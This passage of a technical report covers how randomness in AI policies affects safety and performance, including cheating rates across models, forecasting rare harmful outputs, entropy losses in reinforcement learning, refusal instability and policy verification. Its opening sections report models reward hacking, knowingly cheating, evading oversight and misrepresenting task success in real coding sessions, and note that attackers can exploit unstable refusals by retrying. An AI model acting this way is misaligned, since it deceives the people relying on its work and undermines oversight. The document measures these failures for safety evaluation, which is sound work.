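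OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At that rate, 100 independent runs have a 55% chance of including at least one case of cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, which raises that chance to 98%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, so both models are more likely than not to cheat in a single run.

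These rates average over very different scenarios, so they can't be treated as the p of a single random draw. Suppose all of a model's 0.8% came from one of the 25 scenarios, where it cheated in 20% of runs. An operator whose work resembled that scenario would have a 67% chance of at least one case of cheating within five runs, while an operator whose work never did would have none. The 55% is right only for an operator whose runs are spread across the scenarios as they were in the test.

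Other measurements suggest that the rate depends heavily on the scenario. Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the lowest of any model on CheatBench, but more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's test. In the pressure test that Sehwag and Siegel describe, giving the harmful tool an innocent name raised o3's rate under the most pressure from 10.5% to 40.3%, even though the model had been told that the consequences were the same.

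The rates also don't measure how much of the misconduct comes from sampling. If an agent cheats in one of five repeats of the same task, the cause is probably something random, perhaps its own sampling or timing in the test environment. Randomness probably explains little of the cheating when an agent cheats in all five. Much of the evidence suggests this more consistent kind of cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models which cheated knew users didn't want this and disavowed it when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit written rationale for the exploit.

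Rogero also reproduces results from a METR test in which cheating occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. These rates look much more like action C with a learned value of 1.1 than −4. Lowering the temperature would probably not reduce the cheating and might increase it.

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research group Transluce published in August 2026, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% involved severe cases of evading oversight, and about 2% involved severe misrepresentation of success. Between about 2% and 4% of sessions therefore had at least one of these problems, depending on how often the two occurred together. If a company runs 50 sessions a day, and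 they are independent and resemble those in the sample, it has a 64% to 87% chance each day of at least one severe case.

All of these counts leave out any cases the review missed. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that although human reviewers confirmed every case in its counts of cheating in agents' test runs, its search tool may have overlooked others. If a test caught only four cases in five, an observed rate of 0.8% would mean a true rate of 1%, and the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 runs would be 63% instead of 55%.

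### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that happens once in 100,000 queries has only a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, and a popular language model answers far more queries than that every day. Counting failures directly would take an impractical number of test runs, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the queries that came closest to causing a failure.

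Their method starts from what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model always refuses in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Developers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the same query. If the behaviour is producing one specific harmful sentence, they can instead calculate it from the model's token probabilities, without generating any responses.

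The method next gives each query a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line.

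In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose p is 10^−6 for the top 1 query in 100 and 10^−4 for the top 1 in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the top 1 in 10,000. Two more steps give a forecast of about 6.5% for the top 1 in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

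Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safe to release.

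The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In many of these cases the true probability was probably tiny, and mistaking one in a trillion for one in a billion rarely matters. The average absolute error in probability was below 0.02.

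They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across a whole deployment, with one random response per query. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. Such forecasts are most useful when the expected number of failures is far from one, because errors in the underlying probabilities then matter less. If the forecast is one expected failure, the chance of at least one is 63%, but a tenfold error either way means the real chance could be anywhere from 10% to nearly 100%. If the forecast is 0.001 expected failures, even a tenfold underestimate leaves the chance at 1%.

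Two assumptions limit the method more than its statistical error does. The first is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which fails if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. The second is that the line continues to billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect it to, but they tested it only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set.

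The same elicitation probabilities can also show the effect of switching off the randomness, so that the model follows the mode policy and always takes the most likely answer. In a second experiment, researchers gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of which was a misaligned action such as seeking power. They forecast how often the probability of the misaligned answer would exceed 50%, which is when the mode policy would choose it. If a deployment has 10,000 questions, each with a 0.1% probability of a misaligned answer, a model sampling at T = 1 will almost certainly give at least one, but the mode policy will give none. If a question has a 60% probability of a misaligned answer, the mode policy will give that answer every time, compared with 60% of the time under sampling.

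For single choices like these, operators can convert a measurement from one temperature to another. At T = 0.5, a misaligned answer's probability would fall from 10% to 1.2%, or rise from 60% to 69%. The conversion fails for longer responses because temperature acts on each token separately, so developers have to repeat the measurement at the temperature they intend to use.

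## Measuring the task performance given up

Operators also need to know how much worse a random policy does its job. Its score can drop for two reasons. The policy sometimes samples actions that are worse than its most probable one, and this sampling loss disappears when operators turn sampling off. The policy may also have learned worse behaviour because its training objective rewarded entropy, and this learned loss remains without sampling.

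Separating them requires scoring three policies on the same task: the sampled policy, its mode policy, and a comparison policy trained without an entropy reward.

sampling loss = mode policy's return − sampled policy's return

learned loss = comparison policy's return − mode policy's return

Suppose a sorting robot handles 85 parcels an hour when it samples its actions and 92 when it always takes the most probable one, while a comparison policy handles 100. Turning off sampling recovers 7 parcels an hour, and only retraining can recover the other 8. Either loss can also be negative.

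### Sampled actions against the most probable action

Haarnoja and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2018, when they introduced soft actor-critic. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they compared the return from sampling actions with the return from always taking the mean of the policy's distribution, which they used to approximate its most probable action. Taking the mean generally gave a higher return, and they noted that making the final policy deterministic often gives the best performance. They also warned that the mean is not necessarily the action with the highest return, because the policy was trained to maximize entropy as well as return.

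The soft actor-critic paper's main comparison with other algorithms used mean actions for soft actor-critic but randomly sampled actions for soft Q-learning, an older maximum-entropy method. Some of soft actor-critic's lead may therefore come from the performance soft Q-learning lost through random sampling.

A much larger test came from Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*. They trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, for 10 million steps per agent. They then played 100 episodes with each agent under each of eleven rules for choosing actions, including the mode policy and five sampling temperatures. These are the mean scores at the lower temperatures:

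| Game | Mode policy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 |
| Boxing | 98.17 | 98.11 | 98.02 | 96.57 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 |
| Freeway | 21.41 | 21.37 | 21.36 | 22.00 |
| Kung Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 |
| Pong | 21.00 | 20.99 | 20.95 | 20.84 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 |

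The mode policy did best in Boxing, Pong and Qbert, and a rule with low or moderate entropy did best in the other five games. This count favors randomness because it compares the mode policy with the best random rule for each game. Sampling at T = 1, which leaves the trained policy unchanged, beat the mode policy only in Alien, Breakout and Freeway. In Kung Fu Master, sampling at T = 0.1 raised the score by 37%, while sampling at T = 1 lowered it by 40%.

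Some of the gains are also small enough that they could be due to chance. The 12-point gain in Enduro is about one standard error even if all 500 episodes per rule are independent, and picking the best of ten random rules after seeing the scores favours rules that scored well by chance. The 57% gain in Breakout is much harder to explain by chance. Jang and colleagues suggest that the deterministic agent gets trapped in a repetitive pattern there, and that an occasional random move gets it out.

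Average scores can hide changes in the worst score. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, sampling at T = 1 lowered the average score by only 0.16 points, but the worst score fell from 21 to 14. At T = 2, the worst score was −19. In Breakout, however, sampling at T = 0.5 raised the worst score from 6 to 22.

Jang and colleagues measure spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. They highlight a rise in Pong from 0.00 to 2.90, but the 2.90 comes from an unusual rule that drops the two lowest-rated actions and flattens the probabilities of the rest. That rule's mean score was only 2.8, and dividing by a number close to zero inflates the coefficient. At T = 2 the coefficient was 0.38. The standard deviations differ much less, at about 8 points under the unusual rule and 5.6 points at T = 2.

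They also attribute the losses to the agent's value network, which they conclude overestimates outcomes in situations it rarely saw in training. Their evidence is that the outcome after an improbable action was usually worse than the network had predicted. This doesn't support their conclusion, because the network predicts the average result over all the actions the policy might take. Even a perfect prediction should be too high after a worse-than-average action.

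The study covers one algorithm, with only a small entropy bonus, on games with few possible moves. Jang and colleagues think an agent trained with soft actor-critic might lose less performance from sampling, since its training prepares it to act randomly, but they didn't test this.

In some games, the mode policy, which always takes the agent's most probable action, does worse than a uniformly random policy. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, evaluated 48 PPO agents on eight games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each agent played the same unfamiliar levels with sampled actions and with its most probable actions, and a uniformly random policy played them too. In Miner, the sampled policies averaged 5.93, the random policy 1.17 and the mode policies 0.60. In Fruitbot, the mode policies did better than the sampled policies,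 scoring 25.8 against 22.9.

A likely cause is that the mode policy gets stuck repeating the same moves, as Jang and colleagues suggest for Breakout. Another possible cause is that several ProcGen buttons do the same thing, so the mode policy can miss the most probable behaviour when that behaviour's probability is split between buttons. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing, but the scores didn't improve.

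Most of these agents had little training and were still quite random, so the gap in Miner is probably larger than it would be for a finished product. But the gap does show that operators can't assume the mode policy is the trained policy with the mistakes removed.

### How an entropy reward teaches worse behaviour

Learned loss is easiest to see in the toy problem from Zhang and colleagues, where the good state pays +1 in a narrow band and −20 elsewhere, and the bad state always pays −1. An action is a number between −1 and 1, so the possible actions span a width of 2 and the band has a width of 0.2. With continuous actions, the sum in the soft value formula becomes an integral: the width of each range of actions times exp(reward/alpha). With alpha at 1 and no discounting, the soft values are

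good state: ln(0.2 × e + 1.8 × e^−20) ≈ ln(0.2e) = −0.61

bad state: ln(2 × 1/e) = ln(2/e) = −0.31

The agent earns 2 more points of reward in the good state, but it has to stay within a range a tenth as wide, which loses it alpha × ln 10 points, or 2.30 when alpha is 1. The gain and loss are equal when alpha is 2/2.30, or about 0.87. Below that, the good state scores higher in training.

At an alpha of 1, the sampled policy averages −0.15. Its mode policy always goes to the bad state and gets −1, while the best possible policy gets +1. The learned loss is therefore 2 points and the sampling loss is −0.85, so turning off sampling makes the result worse.

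Near the balance point, lowering alpha from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the sampled policy's average return only from −0.04 to +0.10, but it raises the mode policy's return from −1 to +1. A team that tracks only sampled scores during training could miss the mode policy's improvement.

In practice the error was larger than in the exact calculation. Soft actor-critic represents its policy as a single bell curve, which must be much narrower than the band to avoid the −20 on either side. This lowered the good state's soft value to about −1.70, below the bad state's −0.49.

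Zhang and colleagues prove that someone could build a similar trap into any task with continuous actions. The construction adds an intermediate state between a chosen state and each of its possible next states. From there, actions in one range lead to the original next state, while actions in another end the run with a fixed reward. The designer picks that reward and the widths of the two ranges.

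Suppose alpha is 1 and the original next state has a soft value of 5. The designer gives the continuing actions a width of 1 and adds a range of actions 17.4 wide that end the run with 4 points. The intermediate state's soft value is then ln(e^5 + 17.4e^4), which is 7. Under ordinary optimisation its value is still 5, because the best action there is to continue. But a maximum-entropy policy is more likely to choose it than an alternative with a soft value of 6, and once there it ends the run 86% of the time.

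The designer can adjust the widths and rewards to give the intermediate states any soft values, and so make the maximum-entropy policy choose actions at the chosen state with any probabilities. The best ordinary policy stays the same. Doing this at every state produces a task in which the maximum-entropy policy gets as little reward as the worst policy in the original task. More training doesn't help, because this policy scores highest on the maximum-entropy objective.

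The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. The designer also chooses the task after seeing alpha. When the task is fixed, a low enough alpha makes the loss arbitrarily small, as in the toy problem.

For a task with a finite list of actions, the loss in return has a simple upper limit. An optimal maximum-entropy policy maximizes return plus alpha times entropy. The best deterministic policy has zero entropy, so the maximum-entropy policy's return can fall short of the best by at most alpha times the entropy it collects. Over 1,000 steps with an average entropy of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.01, that is 5 points. The limit assumes training has found the optimum, and it applies to the sampled policy but not to its mode policy, which always takes the most likely action.

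### Vehicles, quadrotors and legged robots

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in three simulated control tasks: keeping a car on a curved track at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a path, and walking with a four-legged robot. They trained soft actor-critic with alpha at 0.2 and PPO with no entropy bonus, using five random seeds for each. PPO did better on all three tasks. Soft actor-critic learned well in a simplified quadrotor task, where the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch. It failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors separately, but PPO still succeeded.

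To find out why, they trained a second value network on the data that soft actor-critic had collected, but left entropy out of its targets. In a state where the car was about to leave the track, the second network's values had a clear peak at steering back and braking, which is also what PPO did. The soft values, which include entropy, were high over a broad region because the agent could act very randomly in states further off the track, and the policy steered away from the path. In the quadrotor task, the soft values were similarly higher for too little thrust to stay up. Since both networks learned from the same data, a lack of exploration can't explain the difference.

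They then built an adaptive variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that ignores future entropy where it misleads. At each state it samples several actions and compares their soft values with their ordinary values. If the two sets are similar, it updates the policy with the soft values, and otherwise it uses the ordinary ones. These were the mean returns, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Task | Soft actor-critic, alpha = 0.2 | Automatically tuned alpha | SAC-AdaEnt |
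|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2,004 (868) | −1,552 (637) | −1,250 (725) |
| Quadrotor | −475 (245) | −667 (233) | −248 (45) |
| Hopper | 3,484 (324) | 2,572 (901) | 3,285 (958) |

The quadrotor result is the most convincing, since the adaptive variant roughly halved the shortfall and was much more consistent. The car's improvement is no larger than the standard deviation. Tuning alpha automatically helped the car but hurt the quadrotor, probably because it changes the weight on entropy everywhere at once.

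Zhang and colleagues present the variant as a test of their explanation and don't recommend it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values properly becomes unrealistic when there are many action dimensions. Another weakness is that the similarity measure uses the angle between the two lists of values, so (100, 101) and (101, 100) count as nearly identical even though the best action differs between them.

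The comparison with PPO is weaker evidence about entropy, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, kept soft actor-critic's entropy objective but changed other parts of training. They based the action limits on the robot's joints, started with less random actions, stopped treating time limits as failures, and estimated values over several steps. With these changes, soft actor-critic matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids. Poor engineering therefore probably caused some of the deficit that earlier studies found. It could also have affected Zhang and colleagues' result for the four-legged robot, where they didn't show the two sets of values.

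A cleaner test changes only the entropy term. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) took a version of soft actor-critic for discrete actions and removed entropy from its value estimates, but still rewarded the policy for entropy in its current choice. This greatly improved its scores across 20 Atari games. The policy still acted randomly, but it no longer sought out states for the chance to act randomly there, as it does in the toy problem. However, the original version also did well with a fixed entropy weight carefully tuned for each game, so the size of the weight matters as well as where it applies.

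### Tasks where entropy helped

Removing entropy altogether can reduce performance far more. When Asad and colleagues removed it from both the values and the policy update, their agent stopped exploring too early and its score fell from 0.92 to about zero, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

Zhang and colleagues also found three tasks where soft actor-critic beat PPO. In one, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal, and its reward rises as it gets closer. PPO moved straight towards the goal and stayed in front of the wall, while soft actor-critic went around it. In another, a two-link arm has to swing upright and balance, and PPO settled too soon on a policy that kept letting the arm fall. The third is Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot in the table. Halfway through training, the soft values were higher for leaning forward, which was risky and had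 no benefit yet but led to faster hopping later.

The effect that ruined the car's steering helps here, because it draws the agent away from behaviour that only looks best so far. Haarnoja and colleagues found that both too much and too little randomness hurt performance on Ant. When rewards were small relative to the entropy term, the policy stayed almost uniformly random and learned little. When rewards were large, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck.

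High-dimensional tasks may need more entropy than the usual settings provide. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated humanoid with 61 controllable joints learned a basketball task. With the standard entropy target, some of the three training runs got stuck at a return of about 300. The average return was about 650, well below what the same algorithm reached with a higher target.

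Randomness can improve performance on one machine and reduce it on a similar one. In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025), an agent trained with a stochastic policy earned about ten times the maximum reward of one trained with a deterministic policy, the opposite of what one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' quadrotor results. Sabatini and colleagues call it an open question when entropy helps and when it hurts. A team therefore has to measure the loss on its own task.

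### A measurement procedure

The team should train policies at the alpha it plans to use, at one or two lower values, and with no entropy reward, using several random seeds for each setting. Every version should get the same training budget and tuning effort. If the policy trained without the entropy reward gets stuck, as PPO did at the wall, the learned loss will look negative, and the best policy from any method is then a better comparison.

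Next, the team should run each trained agent twice from every starting condition, once sampling its actions and once taking the most probable action, and score both runs on task reward alone, without the entropy bonus. Using the same starting conditions for both policies makes the comparison much more precise. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across starting conditions, but the difference between the two policies has a standard deviation of only 5, then with 100 starting conditions the standard error of the average difference is 0.5 points. It would be 2.8 if each policy had its own 100 starting conditions. The starting conditions must also vary, because if nothing else in the environment is random, a policy that always takes the most probable action will produce the same run every time it starts from the same condition.

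More runs can't make up for too few trained agents. If three of five agents trained at the same alpha fall into an entropy trap, a thousand extra runs of each will give a precise estimate of how those five perform but little information about how a sixth agent would perform. Keshari averages each agent's runs first and treats each average as one independent result. The choice of test levels also matters. When he compared two network designs on one game, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on which random selection of levels he used. He recommends fixing the selection in advance and including a uniformly random policy, which takes minutes to run and shows whether either score is better than chance.

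A team that tries intermediate sampling temperatures should use some of the starting conditions to choose one, then report its score on the rest. Otherwise luck inflates the reported score, as may have happened with Enduro.

Each average should be reported with the lowest score, the mean of the worst 5% of runs, and the share of runs that fall below the operator's minimum acceptable score. An average sampling loss of 1 point could mean that every run is 1 point worse, or that one run in 100 is 100 points worse. A parcel robot would deliver slightly more slowly in the first case and might fall down the stairs in the second.

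## Testing and verifying a random policy before release

If a team runs a policy n times independently and sees no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but not that it is zero. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a policy that fails at a rate of 3/n has only about a 5% chance of getting through n runs without a failure.

Ruling out rare failures therefore requires very large tests. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number for the second case as 299,572. If one of the n test runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 474,000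 runs.

Most safety tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, testers can conclude that its rate of harmful answers to such requests is below 0.57%. By Kaur's calculations, a model with a true rate of 1% would refuse all 520 requests only 0.5% of the time, but one with a true rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time.

The bound is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that bounds meant to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose testers check 3,000 runs for ten kinds of failure and find none. Each kind has a bound of 0.1%, and adding these gives a bound of 1% on the chance of any failure. But the runs contained no failure of any kind, so the same test also bounds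 that chance at 0.1%. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the test result with whatever else is known about the system.

Testers can also learn more from each trial by making failures more likely to appear. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-teaming campaign, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of benchmark prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, one unsuccessful campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it uses. Testers also have to try the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, because otherwise they can't tell whether the 90% is right.

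### What determinism saves

The rule of three works equally well for deterministic and stochastic policies if every run starts from a fresh situation, drawn from the same distribution as the situations in use. Determinism helps when testers care about one particular situation. If nothing else varies, a deterministic policy does the same thing there every time, so one run is enough. A stochastic policy needs about 3,000 repeats without a failure to bound its failure rate in that situation at 1 in 1,000. Testing 1,000 critical situations this way therefore takes 1,000 runs for a deterministic policy and about three million for a stochastic one.

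Randomness also makes repairs slower to check. If a fault appears in 2% of runs of a situation, engineers need 149 clean runs after a fix to be 95% confident that they have lowered the rate. With a deterministic policy, they need to rerun the situation only once.

Testers who can read the policy's probabilities can look up how likely a harmful action is at a given decision, without running that decision repeatedly. Long tasks are harder to test because a failure may depend on many random draws in a row. For these tasks, testers have to repeat the task, forecast the failure rate from near misses, or use the verification methods described below.

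Repeating runs from the same situation is an inefficient way to estimate the overall failure rate, even with a stochastic policy, because those runs tend to turn out alike. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per situation and ρ is the correlation between them. If testers run 100 situations ten times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate for a clean result, meaning one with no failures, but a clean result from repeated runs is always less informative than one from the same number of fresh situations.

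A published result can be impossible to interpret if the developer doesn't say what was counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses in four of 328 cases. The cases are prompts, and Anthropic sampled five responses to each at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,640 responses. Readers can't work out from these numbers what share of the responses were harmful, which is what matters to users.

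Determinism doesn't reduce the number of situations that testers need to cover. Suppose a deterministic policy fails only when two alarms sound at once. If both alarms sound in one test run in a million but in half of all real runs, 300,000 test runs will probably show no failures, and the policy will fail half the time in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, which Kaur had no data on.

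### Refusals that change from one draw to the next

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, has the most detailed measurements of this problem in language models. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

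Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one kind of response across the 20 settings. The table shows the share that did so across the five seeds at a single temperature:

| Sampling temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
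| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Testing each prompt with five seeds will miss many unstable prompts. A prompt that draws a harmful response 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of producing at least one in five tries.

Some of the measured instability comes from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses with all five seeds to 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the five copies differently for nine of those prompts. At least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero are therefore judge noise. The same check found one case in 643 for Llama. Larsen also used a second judge on Llama and Qwen 2.5. Counting only the responses on which the two judges agreed lowered the flip rate across all settings from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this may also have removed some real variation. The rest of the variation at temperature zero probably comes from the hardware, as the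 section on language-model temperature explains.

Many flips are also between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate across the 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were by far the least stable category, with 89% unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable.

Larsen also measured how often a single test gives the same label as the majority of the five seeds. For Llama, this happened 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. To get above 97% agreement, Larsen recommends one test per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones, and ten if the test mixes temperatures.

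These recommendations are for finding a model's usual response, so they are unsuited to detecting rare harm. If a model refuses a request four times out of five and complies once, a single test that shows a refusal counts as correct because it matches the majority label. Ten samples would reveal at least one harmful response to such a prompt 89% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the model complied at a rate of 1%. By the rule of three, showing that a model complies with a given prompt less than 1% of the time takes about 300 samples.

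Less stable behaviour wasn't more harmful on average. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, where the models flipped most often overall. This may be because responses at high temperature are less coherent, and so less useful to someone asking for help with a crime, rather than because the models were any better at recognising harmful requests.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also found that failure rates for three of four models changed little between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. The rate for the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, fell from about 8% to 3%. But Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and it made up more than three quarters of that model's failures at temperature zero, so the fall may have little to do with harm. With 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero, all four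 models failed on some prompts that had looked safe with three. This is to be expected, since a response with a 2% chance of appearing is absent from three samples 94% of the time, but from 100 samples only 13% of the time.

Random refusals help an attacker who can retry. In Larsen's study, 13% of model and prompt pairs produced at least one full compliance in 20 responses. For half of these pairs, an attacker would need only about two attempts on average to get one.

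### Proving that a deterministic policy never fails

Formal verification checks a whole range of situations at once by calculation instead of sampling. The simplest kind checks a single decision. Engineers specify a range of inputs and an unsafe output, and a program either proves that no input in the range produces that output or finds one that does.

Suppose a robot is d metres from an obstacle ahead. Its network gives driving forward a score of 2d − 3 and turning a score of d − 1, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. Engineers want to prove that it never drives forward when d is between 1 and 1.6. Over this range, the forward score runs from −1 to 0.2 and the turning score from 0 to 0.6. These scores overlap, so the first attempt is inconclusive. The verification program then splits the range of distances at 1.3. In the nearer half, the forward score is at most −0.4 and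 the turning score is at least 0. In the farther half, the forward score is at most 0.2 and the turning score is at least 0.3. Turning scores higher in both halves, which proves the claim for every distance in the range, including those nobody tested.

A real network chains together many such formulas, with bends where neurons switch on and off, and the number of splits can grow exponentially. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) describes single-decision checks as the most mature kind of verification.

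A series of individually reasonable moves can end in a crash. To rule this out, engineers need a model of how the environment responds to each action. A verification program starts with the set of all possible starting states, finds every action the policy could take from them, and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach next. It then repeats this for each later step. If none of the sets contains a bad state, the policy is safe for that many steps. The sets usually include some states that the system can't reach, and this excess tends to grow with each step until the program can no longer distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones.

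### Bounding the probability for a stochastic policy

Now suppose the robot samples its action from a softmax over the same two scores at temperature 1. It has a 27% chance of driving forward when the obstacle is 1 metre away and a 40% chance when it is 1.6 metres away. The proof that turning always scores higher is still correct, but it no longer shows that the robot always turns.

More training or a bigger gap between the scores would make driving forward rarer, but a softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. If the policy can reach a state where a harmful action is available, it has some chance of taking that action, so it can't meet a requirement never to take it. Developers can avoid this problem by blocking the action outright (see the section on constraints) or by using a policy that gives some actions zero probability. Otherwise they need a different requirement,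 such as a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 over the next 100 steps from any permitted starting state.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) presents a way to check such requirements. The method groups similar states into regions, finds the highest and lowest score the network can give each action anywhere in a region, and converts these scores into a range of probabilities. For the robot, the forward score is at most 0.2 and the turning score is at least 0, so the probability of driving forward is at most 55%. The opposite extremes give a minimum of 17%. If the range is too wide, the method splits the region. Splitting at 1.3 metres narrows the range to 21–48%, closer to the true range of 27–40%.

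The program then works out which region each action leads to and repeats the process for a fixed number of steps. Finally, it computes the highest failure probability consistent with all the ranges. The true probability can't exceed this bound but may be much lower. Small errors also build up. If the true risk is 1% per step but the upper end of the range is 2%, the bound after 20 steps is 33%, while the true probability is 18%.

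Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons on three control tasks. With a three-hour limit, they could generally check between 6 and 20 steps, using up to about 24,000 regions. One task was a cruise controller that had to avoid passing the car in front. The upper bound on its probability of failure over seven steps was 62% in a coarse calculation that took half an hour, and 3.1% in a finer one that took two and a half hours. For a pendulum-balancing task, the bound was 5.7% over six steps.

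In the third task, keeping a ball bouncing, the bound was zero over 20 steps. Unless that figure is rounded, no sequence of the policy's actions could make the ball stop within 20 steps, so the policy had no harmful action to take. This result doesn't contradict the argument about softmax policies.

A second method handles larger networks but needs a finite list of states. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state and ask the policy for its action probabilities. They add every state that any of those actions could lead to, then do the same for each new state. If the policy moves up with a probability of 30%, and moving up leads to state B with a probability of 20%, the chance of going to B by that route is 6%. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each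 one to each other one. A program called a model checker then computes the chance of failure within k steps by working backwards:

failure chance from state s with k steps left = Σ (probability of moving from s to s′) × (failure chance from s′ with k − 1 steps left)

The chance is 1 in a failure state and, with no steps left, 0 everywhere else. For the given model this is exact up to rounding, and the size of the network hardly matters because the method only asks the network for its outputs. Gross and Spieker compared the stochastic policy with its mode policy:

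| Game and event | States, mode policy | States, stochastic policy | Probability, mode policy | Probability, stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 123 | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 8,192 | 40,960 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A stochastic policy can reach more states than a deterministic one, so it takes longer to check. In Avoidance, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles, checking time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes.

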